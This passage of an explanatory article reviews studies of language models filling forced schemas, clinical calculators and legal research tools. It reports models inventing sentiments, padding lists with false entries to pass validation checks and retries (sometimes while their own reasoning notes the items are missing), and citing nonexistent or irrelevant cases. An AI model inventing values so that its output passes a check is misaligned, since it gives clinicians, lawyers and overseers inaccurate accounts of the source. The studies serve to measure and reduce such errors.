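A clear instruction did not solve the problem either. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment reduced fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. Opus still mostly avoided fabricating, and phi-4 went from fabricating every time to never doing so, by filling the form with nulls. There were only ten trials per model, but the results suggest that an instruction that works in prose may fail once a schema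 is added.

### Fixed choices, free text and refusals

In a second set of trials, the models processed 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The tickets gave details such as the customer's priority and number of previous contacts. Again, GPT-5.5 fabricated nothing when it wrote prose or had escape values available, but it fabricated something in every form with required fields.

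What it fabricated depended on the type of field:

| Required field | Type | Forms with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Fixed choice | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the free-text field, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quotation was available. The fixed-choice field had no room for such a disclaimer, so the model chose a value such as "frustrated". Required fields with fixed choices therefore most need an escape value, and they are also common in medical records.

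Software may treat a disclaimer in a free-text field as a real answer. For example, if a model writes "no allergy information available" in a field for the name of an allergen, a person will understand it, but software may record it as something the patient is allergic to. An escape value avoids this because the software is programmed to recognize it.

The Claude models never fabricated an answer about the customers. Haiku and Sonnet refused to complete any of the 20 forms with required fields and explained why in prose. Sonnet's refusals are surprising because it had fabricated the public's reaction in 90% of forms with the same kind of required fields. Usman suggests that training may discourage models from attributing invented statements to an individual more strongly than from generalising about a crowd. A model's behaviour on one kind of form does not predict its behaviour on another.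 Usman expects similar results for medical records but did not test any.

Haiku's low rate for the social media posts came from breaking the format in all 40 trials, and Opus broke it in 39 of 53. Refusing in this way is honest, but software that expects a form treats prose as an error. In a hospital, the field would stay empty until somebody filled it in or the software retried. An empty field is still better than a plausible invention, because staff can see that something went wrong.

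On the tickets, Opus refused in a better way, returning a small form of its own with the status "insufficient data" and a reason, which software could recognise and pass to a person. On the social media posts, only GPT-5.5 with the escape value avoided both fabrications and broken forms.

When Usman supplied the transcript of the call, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals did not come from general caution.

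### Lists with a minimum length

Usman's inputs contained nothing for the models to find. A real document is more likely to contain some of the requested items, but fewer than the form requires. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) studied this with 558 real documents from nine datasets, including emails, receipts and clinical case reports. Each document contained zero to six relevant items, such as requests in an email or medications in a case report. Eight open-weight models had to list all of these items under schemas that required at least one, three or five.

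The middle column below covers documents with fewer true items than the schema's minimum of three or five. A list counts as too long if it has more entries than there are true items. The last column is the share of true items missing from the lists, across all documents that contained any:

| Condition | Lists that were too long | True items left out |
|---|---|---|
| No count given | 34.5% | 17.0% |
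| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum shown, plus a line saying fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" permitted | 51.0% | 13.6% |
| Maximum shown in the prompt | 35.7% | 20.9% |

The models often listed too many items even without a minimum, so Barali and Paudel also ran the comparison on only the documents for which a model's list had the right length when no count was given. Stating a minimum made 35.2% of those lists too long, compared with 5.0% for stating a maximum, which changes the prompt just as much.

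Across all the models, about 63% of the extra entries under a displayed minimum were real text from the document but of the wrong kind, and about 30% were invented. A check that searched the source for each extra entry would have passed 46.6% of them. For example, one email contained a single request, for an estimate of how much time the recipient would spend on certain work. Given a minimum of three entries, Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence explaining that the figure would be a guess, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

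Medication lists had the same problem to a smaller degree. On the case reports, displaying a minimum number of entries raised the share of overlong lists by about 15 percentage points. One report named three drugs a patient was taking, but the schema required five. Ministral 3 14B listed the three, then added two entries the report didn't mention, a contrast agent for a heart scan and sedation for a biopsy, each marked "if applicable".

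Barali and Paudel count a padded list as a failure even though the schema asked for three or five entries, and for a medical record that is the right choice. The prompt also told the models to list all the items, and when a document contains only one, no truthful list can meet the schema's minimum. Barali and Paudel fault the padded list because a developer writes the schema before seeing the document. A short list is also still correct, whereas a padded one is wrong and passes every format check.

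The simplest fix was a line telling the model to list all available items if there were fewer than the minimum. On average, this removed the padding caused by the minimum, but the models then left out 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% when the schema gave no count. Four of the larger models, run on hosted services and analysed separately, still wrote longer lists than without a minimum.

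Permitting "N/A" under an enforced minimum reduced the share of lists that were too long from 90.1% to 51.0%. It worked better when the minimum was one. When a document contained no true items, an enforced minimum of one led the models to list something anyway in 82.4% of cases. Permitting "N/A" reduced this to 30.0%, slightly less than the 34.9% when the schema gave no count. A minimum of one is also much more common than a higher minimum. Of 9,542 real schemas, 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of text or records, but only 0.3% required two or more.

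Asking the model to try again made the problem much worse. Barali and Paudel took lists that had fallen short of a displayed minimum and sent them back once with the validation error, as many software libraries do automatically. The share of these lists that were too long rose from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, and it rose to between 44% and 82% for all four models tested this way. Most of the original lists had been truthful, and the error message was an instruction to lengthen them.

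Retries are safer for some errors than for others. Most of the failures Verma recorded involved formatting marks or text over a length limit, which a model can usually correct without inventing anything. But a missing value or a short list may accurately reflect the source. If software retries those automatically, more forms are completed partly because the model has replaced correct gaps with false entries.

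Turning on Qwen3.5-9B's built-in reasoning did not help either. When shown a minimum number of items, the model wrote lists that were too long in more than 80% of cases, up from about 45% without reasoning. In most of those cases, its reasoning included a statement that the document did not contain enough items.

The study did not include closed commercial models, which may pad lists less. GPT-5.5 invented complaints to fill a list in only 3 of Usman's 20 forms.

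### Repairing a medication form

In an invented consultation, a man says that he takes ramipril every morning for his blood pressure but can't remember the dose. He mentions that his wife takes metformin. Nobody brings up allergies. The table shows how a model might fill in a badly designed form and a repaired one:

| Field | Original rule | Possible output | Repaired rule | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
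| Medications discussed | No such field | None | "Yes" or "no" | Yes |
| Medications | At least two entries | Ramipril, metformin | Any number of entries, including none, for drugs the patient takes | Ramipril |
| Dose | A number of milligrams | 5 | A number of milligrams, or null if not stated | Null |
| Allergy status | "None known" or "has allergies" | None known | The same, plus "not mentioned" | Not mentioned |

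All three false entries in the original form look ordinary. The transcript contains the word "metformin", 5 mg is a common dose of ramipril, and many patients have no known allergies. The allergy entry is the most dangerous, because a doctor may rely on it when prescribing.

An empty medication list could mean that the patient takes nothing or that nobody asked. The first field in the repaired form shows which is the case.

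Removing the minimum and adding escape values allow the model to answer truthfully, but don't ensure that it will. The model may still invent a value, or it may use null for a dose that the patient did state, which is an omission. A hospital can test for both errors by running the model on each consultation twice, once with the relevant sentence and once without it. The model should fill in the field the first time and use the escape value the second.

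### The dispute over formats and reasoning

Researchers have also argued since 2024 about whether fixed formats make models worse at reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models of that period often scored lower on arithmetic problems and word puzzles when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. Stricter formats generally lowered scores more.

Part of the damage came from the order of the output. On one puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON reply. A model writes from beginning to end, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it.

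In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied for .txt, a company that sells structured-output software. He showed that the original study's prompts for the two formats were not equivalent. One JSON prompt told the model to use a tool without describing the tool or mentioning JSON. When he reran three of the tasks on one of the same models with better prompts, structured output scored one to four percentage points higher than ordinary text. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) accepted that the study had major flaws but argued that its conclusion could still hold in some cases.

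Later experiments separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that asking caused most of the accuracy loss in six open-weight models. The request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for constrained decoding, which enforces the format. Three of the four commercial models tested lost almost nothing when asked for a format, and some improved. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same in tests of eleven open-weight models and found that constrained decoding did as well as free writing or better.

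A schema can still greatly reduce accuracy when a task is close to the limit of what a model can do. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave four models difficult mathematics problems with a long schema that required several kinds of explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without the schema, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%, largely because it reached its length limit before finishing. This may explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model with their own schemas. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 34%, and a longer limit did not remove the loss.

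The most extreme result came from forcing GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call. It wrote only the contents of the call, without reasoning first, and scored 10%, compared with 60% in ordinary text. Haiku and GPT-4o-mini recovered at least four fifths of what they had lost when they could reason in prose before filling in the form. Lee and colleagues also found that reasoning first recovered most of the loss.

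The original claim was therefore too broad, but it led to useful advice. The tests covered mathematics and logic, whereas copying a drug's name into a field takes little reasoning. Deciding whether the patient still takes the drug may take more, especially if several notes conflict. A form can leave room for that reasoning by putting a field for the relevant evidence before the answer field, or a second model call can fill in the form from a finished note.

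### What schemas do well

Requiring an answer can make a model invent one, but it can also make the model look for a real one. A required field for allergies, for example, can prompt it to search the transcript for them. In Barali and Paudel's study, the enforced minimum produced the most padding but also halved the share of true items left out. At Tortus, a function call with four fixed headings and detailed style rules produced notes with no major omissions.

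A fixed list of choices can also make a correct answer more likely. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode, an OpenAI and Google feature that produces valid JSON, often matched or beat ordinary text on classification tasks. With JSON mode, Gemini 1.5 Flash was markedly better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. The researchers suggest that limiting the possible answers reduced selection errors. This works when the right disease is on the list, but a real patient may have one that isn't.

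Record systems need output in a reliable format. A diagnosis code field can't accept a paragraph, and one misplaced bracket can stop a whole form from loading. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the model released with that feature in 2024 followed complex schemas in 100% of the company's tests, while an older GPT-4 model did so in fewer than 40%.

Once information is in separate fields, ordinary software can check it. Verma's schemas included rules that compared fields, such as checking that a stated count matched the number of entries. A hospital could check that each drug in the treatment plan appears in the medication list, or flag a dose outside the usual range. Such rules can catch contradictions without another call to a model, but they can't show that a plausible entry is true.

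Escape values such as "not mentioned" are also useful data. If an allergy field has this as a separate value, software can prompt the clinician about allergies before the patient leaves, and a clinic can count how often nobody raised the subject.

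## Taking numbers from databases and calculators

Many of the numbers in a clinical document, such as temperatures and blood results, are already in the hospital's databases. A model that copies them into a note may change some or add others. Ordinary software can copy them exactly, and a calculator can work out other values from them.

### Nursing handovers at three hospitals in Taiwan

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that Taipei Medical University added to the nursing software at its three hospitals in October 2024. The model drafts handover documents, which nurses use to brief the next shift on each patient. Software fetches the patient's data from the hospital's record systems, sends each part, with its own prompt, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and assembles the answers into a draft.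 A nurse then corrects and confirms the draft.

One prompt told the model to extract the patient's vital signs from the past eight hours and list them in order. During development, the model sometimes added an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. Even a correctly calculated average can mislead. For example, readings of 36.8, 36.9 and 39.1°C average 37.6°C, which hides a high fever.

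The team rewrote the prompts to forbid new values and inferences, and required a nurse to review every draft. They still considered the risk unacceptable for vital signs, so the software now displays these directly from the record. They kept the model for narrative text such as radiology reports, where it seemed more reliable.

Chen and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the text and give no count of invented values before or after the stricter prompts, so the decision rests on their judgement. The decision was easy for vital signs because nurses lose nothing when software shows them the stored readings.

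The team may not have applied the same reasoning to other numbers. The published prompts also tell the model to extract blood glucose readings and laboratory results and to mark results outside the normal range, which software could do without a model. However, the published prompts still include the abandoned one for vital signs, so they may describe an earlier version.

The logs cover about 327,000 handover documents from October to December 2024. Nurses finished documents about 63 seconds faster on average than in September, before the change (95% confidence interval 54 to 73 seconds). The model cost about two US cents per document. The comparison is limited because it has only one month of earlier data and no hospitals without the model.

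Chen and colleagues estimate a total saving of 474 to 981 hours a month, but they multiplied the time saved by the number of patients instead of the number of documents. Using the number of documents gives roughly 1,900 hours.

Nurses edited about 73% of the drafts. The logs do not show whether they were correcting errors, adding information or changing the wording.

### The four steps of a tool call

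The hospital's software in Taipei selects which data to fetch, whereas in other systems the model does this by making a tool call. As Ahn (2026) explains in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, the software that runs the tool then returns the result to the model as further input.

Suppose a doctor asks for an estimate of a patient's kidney function. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. For a man, the formula is:

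*creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL)*

For a man of 80 who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL, this gives 60 × 60 ÷ 108, or about 33 mL/min. An error can occur at any of four steps:

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tool | The model requests the Cockcroft–Gault calculator | It requests a different formula, or guesses without a tool |
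| Fill in the inputs | Age 80, weight 60, creatinine 1.5 | It enters age 60 |
| Run the tool | The calculator returns 33 | The calculator's code contains a mistake |
| Report the result | The note gives 33 mL/min | The note gives another number or omits the result |

If the model enters age 60, even an accurate calculator returns 44. That looks as plausible as 33, but the difference can affect treatment. For example, the US label for alendronate, an osteoporosis drug, advises against it when creatinine clearance is below 35 mL/min. With the wrong age, the patient would appear to be above that limit.

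Some wrong inputs are easier to catch. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and this patient's level would be about 133 in those units. If the model enters 133 as though it were in mg/dL, the calculator returns 0.4 mL/min, and a simple range check can reject that result. A range check can't detect the wrong age, because 60 is an ordinary age. Software could prevent that error by taking the patient's date of birth from the record, so the model never has to enter the age.

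### How much calculators help

Ahn reports on a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which Goodell and colleagues tested models on clinical calculations with and without tools. Calculators built for the specific tasks reduced wrong answers from 88% to 16% for systems based on LLaMA, an open-weight model, and from 64% to 4.8% for systems based on GPT models. The calculators helped more than letting the models look up reference material or run their own code.

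*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,100 test questions from MedCalc-Bench Verified. Each question asks for one calculation from a patient's note, and together they cover 55 calculators. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each calculator in advance. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read each note and filled in the program's inputs. The researchers had given Qwen extra training for this job, but that training added only three percentage points to the final score.

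This system answered 86.7% of the questions correctly. A version of Qwen3-8B that was trained to answer directly, without the programs, got 69.5% right.

Exact arithmetic may explain only part of the improvement. Zhong and colleagues also cite other researchers' results, including a score of 82.0% for GLM-4.6V when its prompt contained the calculator's rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.2% when it could write and run its own code. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that having the correct formula matters a great deal even when the model does the arithmetic itself.

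Of the system's 146 wrong answers, 80 came from wrong inputs and 66 from the programs or the way they presented their answers. One input error affected a HEART score, which estimates risk in patients with chest pain. The patient took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but Qwen did not record high cholesterol as a risk factor, so the score was 4 instead of the expected 5. Qwen's answer is defensible because doctors also prescribe atorvastatin to people with normal cholesterol. The error count therefore depends on how much inference the reviewers expect, as it does with inferred diagnoses in clinical notes.

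One of the program errors was a bug in converting steroid doses. The program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", which contains it, and so treated hydrocortisone as cortisone. It returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone, while the benchmark's answer was 6.03 mg. The benchmark's answer also looks slightly low, since the usual equivalence of 20 mg of hydrocortisone to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone gives 6.11 mg.

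A program with a bug like this makes the same mistake in every case of the same kind, but once somebody finds the bug, a single correction fixes it for every later patient.

When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without looking up the rules, they gave the right answer in only 74.5% of cases, even with correct inputs. When it had the published rules and could repair each program after testing it on eight examples, the figure rose to 94.9%. The researchers chose the examples at random, so the tests could miss rarely used parts of a program.

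Published calculators can also be wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the code behind the original version of the benchmark. The errors included wrong numbers in a widely used kidney formula and typos that set parts of a risk score to zero without warning.

Automatically built collections need similar checks. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write more than 2,000 risk calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. Ahn reports that 87.6% had correct computing logic, based on a manual review of 100 of them. Most of the faulty ones lacked a program that would run, which is easier to notice than a wrong score.

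### Choosing the tool and filling in its inputs

Most benchmark questions name the calculator to use, but a doctor may simply ask about a patient's risk of stroke. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCalc-Pro*, tested both situations. In the second, the question described only a clinical goal, and the case required several calculators. The errors moved from one step to another:

| Step where the error occurred | Question names one calculator | Question gives a goal and needs several calculators |
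|---|---|---|
| Finding and choosing calculators | 7 | 883 |
| Filling in the inputs | 929 | 237 |

Zhao and colleagues report examining 50 errors by hand, so software presumably classified most of the errors. The difference is still far too large for a few misclassified cases to explain. When a test names the calculator to use, its results are little evidence of whether a model can choose one.

More inputs also mean more chances for error. In the same study, the system got 69% of results right for calculators with up to three inputs, but only 43% for those with more than seven. Zhong and colleagues' system filled in 97.5% of individual inputs correctly. Their calculators had about six inputs on average, so if errors were independent, about 14% of calculations would contain at least one wrong input. Wrong inputs led to wrong answers in only 7.3% of calculations, partly because errors cluster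 and some do not change the result.

Checking the inputs before running the calculator can help. Zhao and colleagues' software checks that every input is present, has the right type and unit, and is one of the permitted options. A model then compares the inputs with the patient's text. If a check fails, the model extracts the inputs again.

The researchers tested these checks on 62 cases in which one calculator needed the result of another. Without the checks, the share of inputs extracted correctly fell from 88% to 69%, and the share of correct final results fell from 76% to 65%. They removed all the checks at once, so the effect of each one is unknown. In the kidney example, only the comparison with the patient's text could catch the wrong age.

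Fetching data from a database adds another source of error. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on querying an artificial hospital database, choosing suitable calculators and computing the results. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose 67% of the required calculators and retrieved 71% of the required data, but only 34% of its calculations were correct. Models sometimes wrote queries without checking how the database was organised, and kept repeating a query after it had failed.

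Failure to use code was probably not the main reason the stronger models got calculations wrong, although the paper criticises the models for rarely using it. GPT-5 almost never ran code and got 27% of calculations right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran code more than once per task on average and got 28%. A calculator can't help much when the model has chosen the wrong formula or retrieved the wrong data. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

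### Reporting what the tool returned

A model can misstate a result even after the right tool has returned it. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, collected 9,163 answers that four open-weight models gave right after receiving a tool's output. The questions covered many subjects, including medicine. Two LLM judges looked for errors, and GPT-4o reviewed the answers that both had flagged and a sample of those on which they disagreed.

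This process identified 2,155 faulty answers, or about 24% of the total. The true rate is uncertain because GPT-4o reviewed only 15% of the disagreements. Among the faulty answers, about 53% added something the tool's output did not support, 33% left out information the user needed, and 14% (about 3% of all answers) contradicted the output. Contradictions may be the most dangerous of these errors when the output is a laboratory value or a dose.

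General-purpose models were poor at detecting contradictions. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 were given a prompt that defined each kind of error, and scored about 55 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of contradictions found with the share of alarms that were correct. Most of the test examples were artificial, so the scores might differ on real answers.

Ordinary software can do part of this job more reliably by checking that every number in the answer also appears in the tool's output, allowing for rounding. In the kidney example, this check would catch a note that gave 38 mL/min when the calculator had returned 33. It would miss a correct number with the wrong date or label, such as yesterday's potassium level described as today's.

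In a stricter design, the model could leave a marked gap where the number belongs, and software could insert the calculator's result. A nurse or doctor would still have to check that the sentence described the number correctly.

### Missing and outdated values

When a number is already in a database, the safest approach is for software to copy it into the calculator and the finished document, while the model writes the surrounding text. This removes most chances for the model to alter the number. The approach doesn't work for numbers that exist only in speech or free text, such as a weight that a patient mentions or the size of a lump in a radiology report. A model still has to extract those numbers, and someone has to check them against the source.

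Missing information is harder to handle. Zhong and colleagues prompt the model to enter null for a required value that the note does not support, but "false" for a yes-or-no risk factor that is absent. If nobody asked whether a patient smokes, the model could follow this rule and record the patient as a non-smoker. The calculator would then return a precise score that might be too low. It would be safer to keep "not mentioned" as a separate value and have the calculator show the lowest and highest possible scores.

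Like other automatic retries, a check for missing inputs can lead the model to invent a value to pass it. *MedCalc-Pro* could not measure this risk well because it used cases selected to have enough information for the calculations. Ivanov and colleagues report that when they deleted fields from a tool's output, models tended to supply plausible values instead of flagging the information as missing. They do not report how often this happened.

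The Taipei prompts for six sections, including radiology reports and surgical records, included instructions for what to write if there was nothing to report, but those for vital signs, blood glucose and laboratory results did not.

An outdated value is also dangerous because it passes every check against the record. Suppose the 80-year-old's creatinine was 1.5 mg/dL on Monday and 3.0 on Wednesday. The calculator returns 33 mL/min from Monday's value and 17 from Wednesday's. Even 17 may be too high, because the formula is meant for a stable creatinine level and this patient's is rising quickly.

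A time limit prevents some of these errors. The Taipei system fetches laboratory results from only the past 48 hours, so it would not present last month's creatinine as current. But the limit also excludes older results that may still matter, and on Wednesday the system could still present Monday's value as current. Software should attach the date and time to each value, use the newest one in calculations, and state when there is no recent result.

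## Legal research tools that look up sources

Software can fetch a laboratory value exactly because it is stored in a known field, but the answer to a legal question may be spread across several judgments among millions. A research tool has to find those judgments before a model can write anything reliable.

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a lawyer types a question, software searches a collection of judgments and statutes for passages with similar words or meaning. It puts the best matches into the prompt along with the question, and the model answers from them with citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) likens this to working with an open book. A model without retrieval has only what it learned in training, which may be enough for a landmark case but is much less reliable for an obscure one.

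An answer can fail in three main ways:

| Failure | Kind of error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A cited case does not exist | Fabrication | Looking up the citation |
| A real case does not support the claim | Hallucination | Reading the case |
| The search never finds a relevant case | Omission | Another search |

Retrieval helps most with the first failure, because it gives the model real cases to cite. It helps less with the second, and the third is a failure of retrieval itself.

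### Invented cases in court

In 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited many cases ChatGPT had made up. He wrote in his *Mata v. Avianca* order that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it listed 2,203 court matters on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), somebody had cited a real authority for a claim it did not support. The total was 149 in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

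These are counts of detected cases, not error rates. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore misses any invented citation that nobody noticed or that the judge did not mention. Nobody knows how many filings written with AI had no such errors. The rise could reflect wider use of AI, closer checking by courts, more errors per filing or a mix of these.

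eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because few additional cases from 2023 and 2024 have come to light. That argument is weak, since courts have little reason to recheck the citations in cases they have already decided.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

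GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so its error rate may not apply to current models. But the newer models in the test cited more cases per document, and lesser-known ones, so checking the citations can take more work even if the error rate falls.

### Testing products advertised as avoiding hallucination

LexisNexis, one of the two dominant legal research companies in the United States, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at its rival Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations in one of its products "to nearly zero".

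Magesh and colleagues tested three products between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search case law and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, which like Westlaw is a Thomson Reuters product, searches only practical guidance written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents.

They publicly registered their 202 questions before running the tests, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the products got wrong:

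| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A question from a bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether, in one group of states, employers must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case supporting a rule that courts have rejected |
| Simple facts | 30 | Who wrote a particular opinion |

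The researchers graded every answer by hand. An answer was accurate if it was correct and cited suitable sources, and incomplete if the tool refused to answer or cited nothing for its main claims. It was a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that was inapplicable or did not support the claim. Another grader independently scored 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

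This definition requires more than faithfulness to the retrieved text. If a tool accurately summarises a judgment that a higher court has since overruled and presents it as current law, the answer counts as a hallucination.

The last column below is calculated from the other figures, leaving out incomplete answers:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
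|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4, a general model without retrieval, hallucinated in 43% of its answers, more often than any of the three products. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's rate mainly because it often failed to give a full answer. With 202 questions, the 95% confidence intervals are about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

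Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. As with clinical notes, a longer answer has more chances to contain at least one error.

The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could often tell what had gone wrong. These are the shares of each product's hallucinations to which each cause contributed, according to Magesh and colleagues in the 2024 preprint:

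| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because it was overruled or from the wrong court | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, because Westlaw's model often had relevant documents but misread them. In one answer, it wrote that a court had recognised players' ownership of the digital content they created in an online game. The court was only describing what the defendant, the game's maker, had announced.

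A search can also return an unsuitable source when no suitable one exists. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool cited a real case decided by another judge, in which one party was named William Luther.

### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company said that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching case law and statutes, and that the study should have tested Westlaw's tool. The Stanford researchers replied that the company had refused several requests for access to it. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and they found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

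Thomson Reuters also objected that the study included kinds of question it rarely or never saw. It wrote that its own tests, based on how customers use the product, showed an accuracy of about 90%. It described its grading process but did not publish the questions or answers. The objection is fair against using 33% as the error rate for everyday research. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say that their figures do not estimate that rate. However, hallucinations were also common on the general research questions, which are the most typical use of these products.

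LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that a version released in late April 2024 fixed many of the problems. It also said that "hallucination-free" referred to linked citations, which the user could click to open a real document. That promise covers only the first of the three failures. The answer about Judge Wilgarten, for example, failed even though its citation worked.

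### What later evaluations show

Nobody appears to have tested the current versions of these products on the same 202 questions. Publications such as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cite the range of 17% to 33%, but it applies to software from the spring of 2024.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested newer products from both companies on statutory surveys, which compare the law on one subject across many states. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. An ordinary RAG system had scored 70% in earlier work, and STARA, a tool built for researching statutes, scored 83%. These figures measure accuracy on a different task, so they can't show whether the companies' products have improved since 2024.

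The reference answers came from attorneys at the US Department of Labor, and many of STARA's apparent errors were provisions that the attorneys had missed. After correcting for these, the researchers put STARA's accuracy at 92%. That figure is not comparable with the commercial products' 58% and 64%, because better reference answers could raise those scores too.

When a search misses the right case, the model may cite the nearest wrong one. Demir tested this with passages from judgments that cited an earlier case and summarised its holding (what that case decided). He removed the summary and asked models to choose the right holding from a list of five, or answer that none was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

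Six language models could decline to choose a holding, but when none of the listed holdings was right, they still chose one in 38% to 86% of cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini worst. These were mostly small, cheap models using little or no reasoning, so leading models may do better.

Requiring a second model to agree reduced the problem. Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with pplx-decider, a model that gives each option a probability instead of writing text, and accepted an answer only when both made the same choice:

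| Result | Gemini alone | Both models must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong holding chosen | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Question sent to a person although the right holding was listed | 3.0% | 12.7% |

Each wrong citation avoided therefore cost about one unnecessary lookup, a good trade if the citation would otherwise have reached a court.

### A randomised trial with law students

Magesh and colleagues graded raw answers, which lawyers can correct before using. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) studied finished work instead. The researchers gave 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan six realistic assignments, such as writing a client email, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. According to Michigan Law (2025), each student did two tasks with Vincent AI (a RAG tool from vLex), two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two without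 AI. The researchers randomised which tool each student used for each task.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools improved the quality of the work in four of the six assignments. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six, by 50% to 130%.

Students using Vincent AI had roughly the same hallucination rate as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced additional hallucinations, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). But o1-preview deepened the legal analysis more than Vincent AI did. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that a tool combining retrieval with a reasoning model could do better than either tool.

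The trial is good evidence that law students can work faster with a retrieval tool without a large rise in hallucinations. It is weaker evidence that retrieval was the reason, because the two products also differed in their underlying models and design. Each condition produced only about 254 pieces of work, so the trial could easily miss a small increase in a rare error.

These results are compatible with the high error rates in *Hallucination-Free?* because the questions and products differed, and the students could check the sources or discard a doubtful answer before handing in their work.

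### Checking a citation in four steps

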